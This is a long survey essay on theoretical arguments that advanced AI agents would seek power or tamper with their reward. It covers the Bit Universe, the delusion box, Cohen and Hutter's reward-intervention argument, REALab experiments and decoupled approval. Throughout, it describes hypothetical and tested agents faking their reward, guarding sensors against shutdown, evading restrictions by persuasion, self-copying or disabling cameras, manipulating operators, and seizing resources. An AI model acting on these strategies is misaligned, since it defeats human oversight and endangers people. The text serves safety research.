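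The agent is not part of this universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it unsatisfactory that the model separates the agent from its environment and gives it a special status in the laws of physics. Death can be represented crudely by adding a rule that the agent loses all useful actions once certain regions enter certain states. Computing power can be represented by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it has acquired certain resources. They call these rules "somewhat ad hoc", and the theorems use neither.

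An agent outside the world can therefore have reason to strip it of resources, as in the earlier example with the lorries. It needs only a goal about the state of the world and a use for more resources. If one of the regions contained the agent's own machine, the agent would have a reason to spare that region, at least until it had nearly finished its work. The other regions would be no safer, and the agent might also want to use them for extra processors.

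### Whether the goal can forbid it

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. But the argument for catastrophe is supposed to cover many kinds of agent, including some that do care about people. The theorem shows only that those agents will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as governments and charities do every day. An argument that they would disempower humanity must also show that they are likely to encounter an option that drains enough resources from the human region to do so, and that they would judge this worthwhile.

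Thorstad also points out that somebody has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe. If designers give the human region a large weight, the theorems imply that the agent will move resources into it. But the garden example suggests that a large weight isn't enough. It protected the garden from burning but not from becoming 1111, so designers would also have to describe what people want there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are complicated and that an agent's preferences are unlikely to match them. Thorstad replies, fairly, that their paper doesn't argue for this in any detail. They disagree about how hard it is to specify a good goal, which the theorems don't address.

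Thorstad suggests several ways to make an agent less willing to trade away the human region. The agent could have a bounded utility function, be averse to risk, or follow moral rules that limit how it may pursue its goal. It could also estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, then either multiply the act's utility by that probability or its square, or ignore the act if the probability is too low.

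Suppose a drastic act has a utility of 1,000 but only a 10% chance of being acceptable to people, and the best harmless alternative has a utility of 400. Multiplying by the probability reduces the drastic act's score to 100, so the agent chooses the harmless act. But if the drastic act has a utility of a million, it scores 100,000 after one multiplication and 10,000 after two, so the agent chooses it either way. The method is least reliable for open-ended goals, where such large utilities are most likely. Requiring a minimum probability works better, because no amount of utility can make up for falling below it. But both rules depend on what people would think, and an agent that lives among people may be able to change that.

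Thorstad presents these as simple measures that Benson-Tilsen and Soares would need to rule out, and acknowledges there is much more to say about them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either limiting how hard an agent optimises or giving it the right goal. Both sides therefore think a suitable design would avoid the danger, but they disagree about whether designers will find one easily and who has to prove it.

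Thorstad also raises what he calls the "wise fool problem", which is that theorists assume an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity, but represent its preferences with something as simple as a count of 1s. This is a good reason not to read the Bit Universe as a forecast. It doesn't show that cleverer agents would have better goals, since an agent can understand a moral rule without being motivated by it. Thorstad recognises this difference, and says that those who expect agents to have bad motives should give an argument for expecting them.

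### How common the incentive is

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what a given goal would lead an agent to do. Gallow instead considers an agent, Sia, whose desires are random, meaning there is no reason to expect it to like one possible world more than another. How much it likes one world is also independent of how much it likes the others. If Sia faces a single choice between seizing a continent and leaving it alone, it is equally likely to prefer either.

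Gallow does find three biases. When there are more than two options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three options, the one with the most predictable results has a 38% probability of being chosen, and the others have 33% and 29%. Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them in many simple cases, and more likely to choose actions that lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

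A version of Russian roulette shows the difference between having more choices and surviving. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. A Sia that settles on a complete plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more of the possible plans begin with playing.

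Survival in this game is unusual because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing further to decide. Most embedded agents have to stay intact to make later choices, so for them Turner's theorems about keeping options open also point towards survival. Gallow's example still shows that survival matters to such an agent only as a means, and that it will risk its life if this gives it more to choose from.

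Random desires in Gallow's sense can also concern how things come about. Sia might want to calculate the digits of pi and dislike interrupting the calculation, even to convert humanity's atoms into something more useful for calculating. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's utility functions can't represent this preference, because they depend only on the final states of the regions. Allowing such preferences removes much of the convergence. But that result assumes we know nothing about the agent's desires, so it doesn't cover cases where we know the agent has an open-ended goal about the physical world.

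An agent's goals can determine which kind of power is useful to it. Tarsney compares two positions an agent could be in. If there are ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent in the second can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

Suppose an easily pleased agent dislikes only one outcome and values each of the others at 1. In the first position it can rule out the bad outcome and get 1, while in the second it gets only 0.92. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets only 0.11 in the first position, but 0.25 in the second, where it can raise the probability of its favourite. No ranking of the two positions by power would therefore predict both agents' choices. Similarly, an agent that is content with most possible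 futures may put its effort into preventing a few disasters, while one that wants a single rare outcome has more reason to take control of everything that affects that outcome.

Tarsney warns against taking too much comfort from weak biases. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow would answer that "more likely than the alternatives" can still mean very unlikely. For example, hardly anyone asked to pick a number between one and a billion picks 500,000,000, even though people are more likely to pick it than 456,034.

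### What a model would have to contain

All these models are simple enough to prove things about, and Kovarik and colleagues argue that this may be a problem. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model must contain before it can be used to evaluate the usual argument for it. As an analogy, they note that a model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to test the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves.

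They identify five conditions. Whoever builds or chooses the model must at least have tried to make it represent reality reasonably accurately. The other four conditions come from the argument. The things people care about, such as being alive or happy, must not be basic labels in the model, since a choice between actions called "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of saying what help is. The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything. Some outcomes must represent human extinction. The model must also include at least one realistic way for the agent to get around restrictions people place on it.

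Kovarik and colleagues list four such ways and illustrate them with a powerful robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade someone outside to act for it. It might build a second robot that the order doesn't cover. It might rub out the chalk or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the line. Or it might discover something its designers never thought of, such as a way to "hack" human minds.

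Only the case of the chalk and the cameras depends on the agent's place in the environment. The corresponding condition is that any limit on the agent's actions must be made entirely of things inside the environment, where the agent can reach them. Any one of the four ways is enough, so a model could meet all the conditions with an agent outside the environment if that agent had, for example, people to persuade. Kovarik and colleagues note that a model can also give an agent a "copy self" action without embedding it. Their version of the argument therefore doesn't require embeddedness, although embeddedness makes restrictions harder to enforce.

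The Bit Universe does badly by these standards. The agent can burn any bit, but it can't make copies, and it has nobody to persuade because the people in the human region exist only in the accompanying explanation. It also can't burn the rules that limit its actions, because they are not written in bits.

Each condition makes a model more complicated, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met all of them would be too complicated for rigorous proofs. Experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about. They conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to show whether the danger is real.

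If they are right, the lack of a proof is little evidence that powerful AI is safe. It is no evidence of danger either, and an argument that nobody can test deserves less confidence than one that has passed a test. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into smaller problems that simpler models can handle. The returns to safety are one such problem. The calculation is short, but it needs facts about the world that no proof can supply, above all how quickly further reductions in hazard become harder to achieve.

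### Selection instead of incentives

*The convergent dynamic we missed*, an online essay by Remmelt, reaches a more extreme conclusion by a different route. It is about an artificial system that can keep itself going without people, so it must also make its own spare parts. The system would need mines, chemical plants and chip factories, and its code and hardware would change as it replaced worn-out parts.

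Some variants of these parts would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that made those variants more common, even if neither the system nor anyone else intended this. Remmelt calls the process "substrate-needs convergence", because it would gradually shift the environment towards whatever artificial hardware needs. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C, and the finished chips run best when very cold, while human bodies always need something close to room temperature. Remmelt concludes that the process would necessarily kill everyone, and cites an estimate by Forrest Landry that it would take less than 500 years.

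This argument requires only that the system have physical parts that wear out and get replaced. It applies whatever the system's goals are, even if none of them concern the physical world and the system has no self-model. Of all the arguments for global change, this one relies most on embeddedness in the basic sense, because a dualistic agent has no parts in the environment for selection to act on.

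A critic commenting on the essay replied that deliberate planning changes the world much faster than selection does. An AI could also keep many copies of itself that checked one another and shut down any copy that had changed. If 11 copies did this, and each had an independent one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks, the chance of corrupted copies outnumbering sound ones would be less than one in a thousand trillion, because at least six would have to fail at once. If this wasn't enough, the critic suggested, a system that cared about people could move to a different kind of hardware, put most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, or shut itself down. The claim of necessity fails if any one of these measures works.

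Remmelt answered that methods for correcting flipped bits don't extend to more complicated errors, such as the combined side effects of a whole network of factories. A check removes only the variants it can detect and leaves the rest to spread. This is a reasonable point about factories, which have no perfect original to be compared with. But it shows only that some drift could escape control, not that the drift would be fast or would be deadly to people before anyone noticed. The essay gives reasons why selection might work faster on machines than on living things, such as quicker reproduction and ready-made code to build on, but no calculation behind the figure of 500 years.

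The argument from selection is also in tension with the argument from incentives, because a planning agent that wants to preserve its goal has a reason to look for this kind of drift in its own parts and suppress it. Selection would have more effect in a system that planned badly or had no single goal, such as a large population of programs competing for the same hardware.

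## When the reward signal is part of the environment

An agent with no parts in the world is safe from the selection Remmelt describes, but it may still depend on something in the world for its reward. A learning agent needs a physical process, called the *reward channel*, to measure its performance and deliver the result to it as reward. The channel might be a sensor, a program on a server or a person with a keypad, and the agent may be able to reach it.

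Suppose the sweeping robot's computer is outside the world, like that of Ofer's chatbot, so nothing can switch it off. A camera on the ceiling sends the robot a reward of 1 when it sees a clean floor and 0 when it sees a dirty one. The robot earns an average of 0.82 per step if it sweeps whenever the floor is dirty, but 1 per step if it sticks a photograph of a clean floor over the lens.

The photograph raises the robot's reward only while it stays up. If the probability that someone takes it down for good is 1% per step, the extra 0.18 per step adds up to about 18. If the robot can cut that probability to 0.1%, the total rises to about 180. The robot therefore has a reason to guard the camera, much as an embedded agent has a reason to guard its server. It also gives up less reward by guarding than the agent did by taking precautions in the earlier hazard example. Each step of those precautions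 was a step without reward, but once the photograph is up, the robot earns 1 per step whatever it does.

The concern predates the formal models. According to the LessWrong entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't rely on that channel to train it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) argues more generally that reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to gain arbitrary power so that it can intervene in its own reward.

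### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalize this problem. They split the environment into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and a *delusion box* between those events and the agent's senses. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box, which can replace any observation with any other. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions work this way, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to suspect it.

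They consider four agents built like AIXI, which differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future. The *reward-seeking* agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once

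$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The sweeping robot, which earns 0.82 by honest work, therefore needs a probability of about 85%. An agent that earns only 0.2 needs about 56%. Both would probably switch at lower probabilities than these, because the comparison favours honest work.

The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than doing the task, so harder tasks make the box more attractive. If a single false observation is enough and the real task takes 11 steps, the agent needs to assign the box a probability of only about one in a thousand to prefer it, because the ten extra steps halve the value of the real task ten times.

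The *prediction-seeking* agent gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. The real world keeps surprising it, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as a blank screen.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The agent determines everything the box shows it, so the box's output reveals nothing about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent therefore won't use the box consistently, and suggest that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument is about a version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

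This is only a partial solution. A knowledge-seeking agent behaves as designed, but people who want a clean floor didn't want that design. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard makes a similar complaint and notes that the arguments about the other three agents fall short of complete proofs. He proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. If a robot values clean floors in this way and its model includes the camera, it has nothing to gain from the photograph. The difference is goal scope, as with the chess robot and its register. The model still has to contain something that corresponds to a clean floor, and designers have to be able to identify it.

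So far nothing can harm these agents. When the environment can also overwrite their code, the reward-seeking agent may behave like the survival agent described earlier. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace most of what they observe, so they can't see danger coming while they use the box. The reward-seeking agent can replace only the reward and keep watching the world. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to drug use in humans, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It seems the most dangerous of the four for that reason.

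### Two explanations of the same reward

The delusion box is built into the model from the start. In "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne ask whether an agent in an ordinary environment would discover something equivalent. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

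Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the designers can't have chosen a bad measure. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the *distal* hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* hypothesis, it equals the number the camera records. Those numbers have always been the same, so past data fit both hypotheses. But as Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Decoder, the agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, because the agent's reward comes through the camera. That refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent does best by controlling what the camera records.

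Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to benefit. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent loses at most one step's reward by holding up a paper that reads 1. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. With 1,000 steps left, it would gain 400, so the test is worthwhile even if the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of only 0.2%. With five steps left, it would gain 2, and the probability would have to be above 30%.

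Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview, and most of them fail for some kinds of agent.

| Assumption | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | A narrow task that needs no such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | An agent designed to expect the worst from untried actions |
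| The proximal hypothesis is not far less plausible than the distal one | A program that only plays chess |
| Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| The agent's possible actions include some way to secure its reward for good | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents if winning is possible | Opponents that include equally advanced machines |

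The third assumption depends most on the details. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer that evaluates chess games, and it is hard to see which pawn moves could test between the two. An agent that does complicated work in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

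One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this would require a signal, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the new data as well as the distal hypothesis does. This version is slightly more complicated, though, and Cohen would like people to investigate whether enough steps like this could make an agent ignore the proximal hypothesis.

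The sealed room would work only with an agent that values only the reward it receives before the door opens. The operator would be inside with the agent, rewarding it for useful answers, and the agent would gain nothing from plans that bring reward only after the operator leaves. Cohen also points out a weakness of short horizons. An agent that maximises reward over the next hour may be able to break the clock that marks the end of the hour, since the clock, like the camera, is part of the environment.

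### From one camera to all the energy

An agent that controls its camera has to keep people from taking back control. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that anything short of taking over the world would fail, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent might instead set the memory cell that stores its reward to the maximum, but it would still have to protect that cell.

The agent's sensors would still be in danger even after people could no longer interfere with them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of a comet that might strike them. According to Cohen, the agent can always use more energy to build a more secure fortress around its sensors. He and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

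How far the agent goes depends on what it must give up or risk for extra security. In the interview, Cohen imagines it raising the probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Even if failure meant losing all million years of reward, this improvement would be worth at most 0.9 years of reward. An agent with useful work to do might not bother. An agent that already receives full reward has no such work to give up, so the stopping points from the previous section that depended on lost work no longer apply, but the risk of failure remains. If seizing more energy carried a one in a million chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be one year of reward, more than the 0.9 years it could gain, and the agent should leave the energy alone. The conclusion that it takes everything therefore requires the later steps to be almost perfectly safe for it,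 which is most plausible once nobody is left who can resist.

Other advanced machines might resist such an agent, but Cohen doubts this would help people. If those machines also seek reward, the agent could offer to secure theirs along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. He thinks two equally matched agents would cooperate too, since the same comet defence could protect both. He considers it unstable to give one agent the goal of defeating the other, because any small advantage could decide the contest.

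None of this requires the agent's own computation to be part of the environment. If the computation is part of it, the agent has to guard its computer as well as the camera, and open tampering is riskier until the agent is strong enough to overcome people who try to stop it. Cohen therefore doubts that his argument applies to moderately advanced agents that plan far ahead, since they would expect people to shut them down.

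### Whether a trained system wants reward

The interviewers also put to Cohen an objection from Turner, whose essay on the subject is called "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner argues that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming what the system wants. The basic update in a common family of training methods, called policy gradients, shows what he means:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

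Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in a neural network, π is the policy they produce, and α scales each adjustment. The term with ∇ is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. The reward *r* determines how far the numbers move in that direction. The reward arrives after the action, and the formula does not require the network to observe or predict it.

If training rewards the robot for sweeping, the updates strengthen whatever made it sweep, perhaps something like "go to the dirt and brush it up". If the robot never covers the camera during training, no update makes it more likely to do so. It may later learn that a photograph would increase its reward, but that is a reason to use the photograph only if it already cares about reward. A robot that cares about clean floors might avoid the photograph, because the updates that followed would train it to neglect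 the floor. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent leaves its utility function alone for a similar reason.

In Hear This Idea, one of the hosts compares this to breeding dogs. A breeder who picks the best dog from each litter can produce dogs that are good at a task, though none of them learned that anyone was selecting them.

Cohen thinks much of the disagreement is about wording. He describes a chess program as believing that its reward comes from winning, and he thinks this means the same as saying that it just wants to win. In his terms, Turner denies the third assumption, because he describes a system with an enormous built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis. Cohen agrees that the argument fails for such a system but doubts that a highly capable general agent would have this bias.

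The translation misses the difference between being confident in the distal hypothesis and wanting clean floors. If a photograph fell over the camera by accident, an agent that was merely very confident in the distal hypothesis would see its reward rise, discover its mistake and lose interest in the floor. A robot that wanted clean floors would learn the same fact about the camera and keep sweeping. Turner is therefore questioning a premise that comes before Cohen's list, that the trained system chooses actions for their expected reward at all.

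Cohen argues that it would. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each, so it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It may be able to interfere with that observation. Likewise, a chatbot that has learned to seek replies like "perfect, that's great" could try to control what its microphone picks up. Cohen also doubts that anything could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it.

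Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because it selected people for leaving descendants and most people don't make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on events that actually happen. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined cases like that before they arose. This is some reason to expect a trained system's behaviour to fit its reward more closely. But training that makes a system do well in more situations might just as well make it better at the intended task, as long as tampering never increases reward in any of them.

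The weight each argument deserves depends on how the system works. AIXI maximises predicted reward by definition, and a system that searches through plans and ranks them by predicted reward does nearly the same, so Turner's objection has little force for either. It has more force for a network that was trained by policy gradients and does no such search. Language models are harder to place because they are trained on text about rewards and reward-seeking AI before their reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about reward may already be present for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

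An experiment could separate the two views. Researchers would train a capable system with its scorer out of reach, stop all further updates, and then show it convincingly that it could set its own score. The system would then choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward with the task undone. If it reliably chose the reward across many kinds of task, without instructions to maximise reward, that would support Cohen's view. If it kept choosing the task, that would support Turner's, at least for systems of that kind. Catching a system in a shortcut, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests, wouldn't settle the question because it wouldn't establish the system's motive. Some agents do attack their scorers in tests, but that doesn't establish their motive either.

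### Rewards stored in blocks

Most simulations used for reinforcement learning can't produce tampering, because the reward reaches the agent through code that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind platform without this protection. An agent moves around a 3D world collecting apples, and physical objects in the same world, called registers, store its reward.

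The main type of register is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. At each step a *feedback provider*, which stands for the supervisor, moves one block to write the latest reward. If the agent pushes that block, the reading changes only until the provider writes again. But the provider places the block relative to where the other block, the base, originally stood, so if the agent carries the base five units in the direction that raises the reading, every later reading is five too high. By comparison, a small apple is worth only 1.

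The formal version separates the true reward, which measures how well the agent does the task and is used only for evaluation, from the feedback the agent receives. The feedback provider sends a signal *D*, and the agent receives *c*(*s*′, *k*, *D*), where *s*′ is the new state of the world, *k* is whatever the agent asked about, and *c* is a *corruption function*. In REALab, the physics of the blocks determines *c*. The agent's policy isn't stored in blocks, so REALab models an agent outside the world whose reward channel is inside it.

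Kumar and colleagues tested three agents in a room with small apples worth 1 each and large apples worth 10 behind a door that the agent could unlock. An agent trained on rewards went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and ignored the registers, though it scored somewhat less than the demonstrator. The third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and tried to maximise that advice one step at a time. It collected apples until one brought it next to a register, which it then picked up.

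That agent shows that a short horizon is a limited safeguard. It had no reason to cross the room to reach a register, but it tampered once doing so brought immediate reward. A designer could keep the registers far from the apples. That separation is harder to maintain when the supervisor is a person and the task is to talk to that person.

Cohen's and Turner's accounts both predict what the agent trained on rewards did. The blocks were within reach during training, so the agent got high readings when it carried them, and the updates strengthened the habit. Telling the accounts apart would require keeping the registers out of reach until after training. Even then, if a simple agent went on collecting apples, that would be little evidence of how an agent that could reason about the source of its reward would behave. Kumar and colleagues also warn that they have no principled way to distinguish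 active tampering from a failure to keep the registers working. They recommend measuring the corruption and the true reward, and comparing both with a baseline agent's.

### Separating the action from the question

A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), offers a remedy. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor for an approval score for the other, and learns only from that score. The score is meant to take an action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to favour the action with the highest score.

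Suppose the sweeping robot can sweep, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper with the camera, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor sends at that step. In ordinary training, sweeping gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the robot learns to tamper. Now suppose the robot draws the action it takes separately from the action it asks the supervisor about, and each has a 50% chance of being tampering. Whichever action it asks about, the robot is tampering half the time, which adds 5 to the score on average. Questions about sweeping then get an average score of 6 and questions about tampering get 5, so sweeping still leads by 1.

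The general proof has the same structure. If tampering adds an amount *c* that doesn't depend on the question *k*, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr],$$

where δ is the true approval. The extra term vanishes because *c* is independent of *k*, and the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own choices is zero. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for this to work. In REALab, Uesato and colleagues found that standard agents tampered, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did well at the task.

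The guarantee assumes that corruption affects all answers equally. An agent would violate this assumption if it persuaded its supervisor to approve of covered cameras specifically. In the example, if the persuasion added 10 only to questions about covering the camera, those questions would average 5 while questions about sweeping stayed at 1. The method also needs a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term effects in advance, which becomes harder as the agent's plans become more complicated. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption leaves out many realistic forms of corruption, and that no method can learn the intended task if an agent can corrupt its feedback arbitrarily.

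## Agents whose goals concern only a simulated or abstract world

If nothing in our world can bring an agent closer to its goal, it has no reason to tamper with a camera or a supervisor, even when it runs on a computer in an ordinary office. But an agent with an abstract goal can still have a reason to interfere with our world. Bostrom's pi calculator, for example, could use extra processors to compute more digits.

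### Watching a toy world

Suppose engineers write a program whose goal is to design a bridge that carries as much weight as possible in a small simulated world with physics much like ours. An informal proposal for safer AI contrasts two descriptions of such a program. The first describes it as a physical process trying to put a physical computer into a certain state, such as one where the memory cells for the bridge's load hold a large number. The second describes it as an abstract process trying to achieve something in another abstract process, with the computer only a way for us to watch.

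If the first description is right, the program gains by breaking into other computers. With 10,000 steps it might find a bridge that carries 60 tonnes instead of 50, or it might write a larger number into memory.

If the second is right, neither helps. The abstract world contains a designer with 1,000 steps, and what that designer achieves is a mathematical fact that tampering with the computer can't change. If the program tricks the engineers into giving it 10,000 steps, they will be watching a different designer. The original still achieves whatever it can in 1,000 steps, minus any steps it wasted on the trick.

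A commenter objected that the AI could use extra computing power for itself without changing the abstract world. To rule this out, the AI would have to want the result of running itself unmodified, which the commenter thought sounded fatalistic and very hard to build. The proposal's author replied that the AI is also part of the abstract structure, so more hardware in our world wouldn't help that AI. The commenter found this clearer but wasn't sure it had changed their beliefs.

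The bridge designer and the pi calculator both have an abstract subject, but the calculator regards itself as a machine in our world. The designer is safe only if it treats the thing making its decisions as abstract too.

### When the simulation leaks

A designer with 1,000 steps can't work out the consequences of every design exactly, so it needs simplified models of the toy world, which it tests against the simulation. Another commenter pointed out that one of these models might describe our physical world with the toy world running inside it. That model is false of the abstract world, but the tests could still confirm it because they run on a physical computer.

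For example, in real memory chips, reading the same cells very rapidly can flip a bit in a neighbouring cell, an effect called row hammer. Suppose the designer accidentally discovers that it can raise the recorded load this way. Its model of the toy world alone gives each flip a probability of one in a million, while a larger model that includes our world predicts every flip. If the larger model takes 1,000 more bits to write down, and the designer gives shorter models more weight, as AIXI does, the larger model starts with a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. But each flip multiplies its relative weight by a million, or about 2²⁰, so after about 50 flips the designer favours the larger model.

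Engineers could prevent this by giving the designer a fixed model. The commenter doubted that a fixed model would be enough for a powerful agent, since its power comes from searching through hypotheses. This seems right for an agent that has to discover how its world works. It is less clear for one that designs bridges, because people already know most of the physics.

Leaks from the toy world into ours are unavoidable, since the engineers have to read the design, but they are harmless as long as the designer has no reason to exploit them. Leaks from our world into the toy world are more worrying. In one experiment, an evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The search tested its circuits in the real world. The receiver would have failed in a computer model that left out those signals.

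### Using the results

The engineers build the bridge in our world, and if it fails, they find the difference in physics that explains the failure, correct the simulation and try again. This can work for many engineering problems, but not for one that requires reasoning about the real world, such as preventing other people from building dangerous AI. People also rely on a lot of common sense that they would forget to put in the simulation, so the strongest bridge might leave no room for boats.

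A design could also contain an agent. Suppose the bridge has a controller that adjusts its cables and works out what kind of world it is in. It behaves well in the simulation, where it finds a river and some steel, but in our world it finds people it could manipulate and computers it could break into. The engineers could try to reject designs that contain agents, or allow only agents whose goals are restricted to the toy world. One critic asked why anyone who could specify such a restriction wouldn't just specify a friendly AI. The proposal's author conceded that the two might be about equally difficult, though he expected otherwise.

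*Tools want to become agents* describes a similar problem for a system that only suggests plans. If a hospital asks it for the best way to shorten waiting lists, the plan should make good use of everything the hospital controls, including the system itself, so the best plan may be to turn the system into an agent that works to shorten them. A commenter suggested telling the system to do one finite task and stop. The author replied that it could suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop.

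Even a design with no agent in it can mislead the people who choose it. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that an unconstrained search through possible worlds may find one that merely looks attractive to whoever inspects it. It recommends constrained or less thorough searches. In a search for bridge designs, this would mean accepting a bridge somewhat weaker than the best one.

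### A silent Go player and a divided universe

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, evaluates a move by looking at the positions that could follow under the rules of Go. It could legally place its stones so that they spelled out a death threat, and a frightened opponent might resign. AlphaGo never does this because the positions it considers include only the stones, not the opponent's fear, and the threat would be a poor arrangement of stones. A faster computer or a larger board would not change that.

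AlphaGo's actions are confined to the game because its model is narrow, but a broader model would have advantages. If an opponent has ten plausible replies at each of five turns, a program that must prepare for all of them faces 100,000 sequences for each of its plans, while one that could predict the replies would face only one. A system free to learn about its opponents would therefore benefit from modelling them, and might then discover that some of them can be frightened.

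The essay that raises the AlphaGo example also considers a superintelligent question-answering system that can send requests to Wikipedia. Its author guesses that the system's model of these requests would not include security holes, even if Wikipedia had some. That is plausible if the system has only ever seen ordinary requests, but much less so if it was trained on text from the internet, which includes many accounts of how people broke into websites.

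An agent might also leave us alone because it can't reach us. In another thought experiment, the universe has two halves. People in one half give an agent in the other a utility function, and after that nothing can pass between them. If the agent's total utility is the sum of what happens in each half, its actions can change only one term of the sum. It may have an accurate self-model, guard its machine and take every resource in its own half, but it gains nothing by harming the people in ours. (The author sets aside agents that might commit themselves in advance to threats.)

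Giving this agent a good goal would still be hard, and it might fill its half of the universe with something worthless. Only the layout of the universe removes its reason to take power from us. The arrangement is also useless, because nobody in our half can find out what the agent has achieved.

### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, that shares a sealed room with its operator and cares only about its reward for the current episode. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining rewards become 0. The agent's results therefore leave the room only once they can no longer affect its reward for that episode.

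If an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI earns a reward of 0.6 per step, it loses 30 in reward by talking the operator into leaving halfway through. Whatever the operator then does in the outside world comes too late to make up for this loss. BoMAI might seek power over the operator, but only inside the room.

But the rewards are stored in a computer, and BoMAI might be uncertain which physical event counts as its reward. It could be the number the operator types or the number in a certain memory cell. These have always matched, like the magic box and the camera in the previous section. If the reward is the number in the memory cell, BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the cell.

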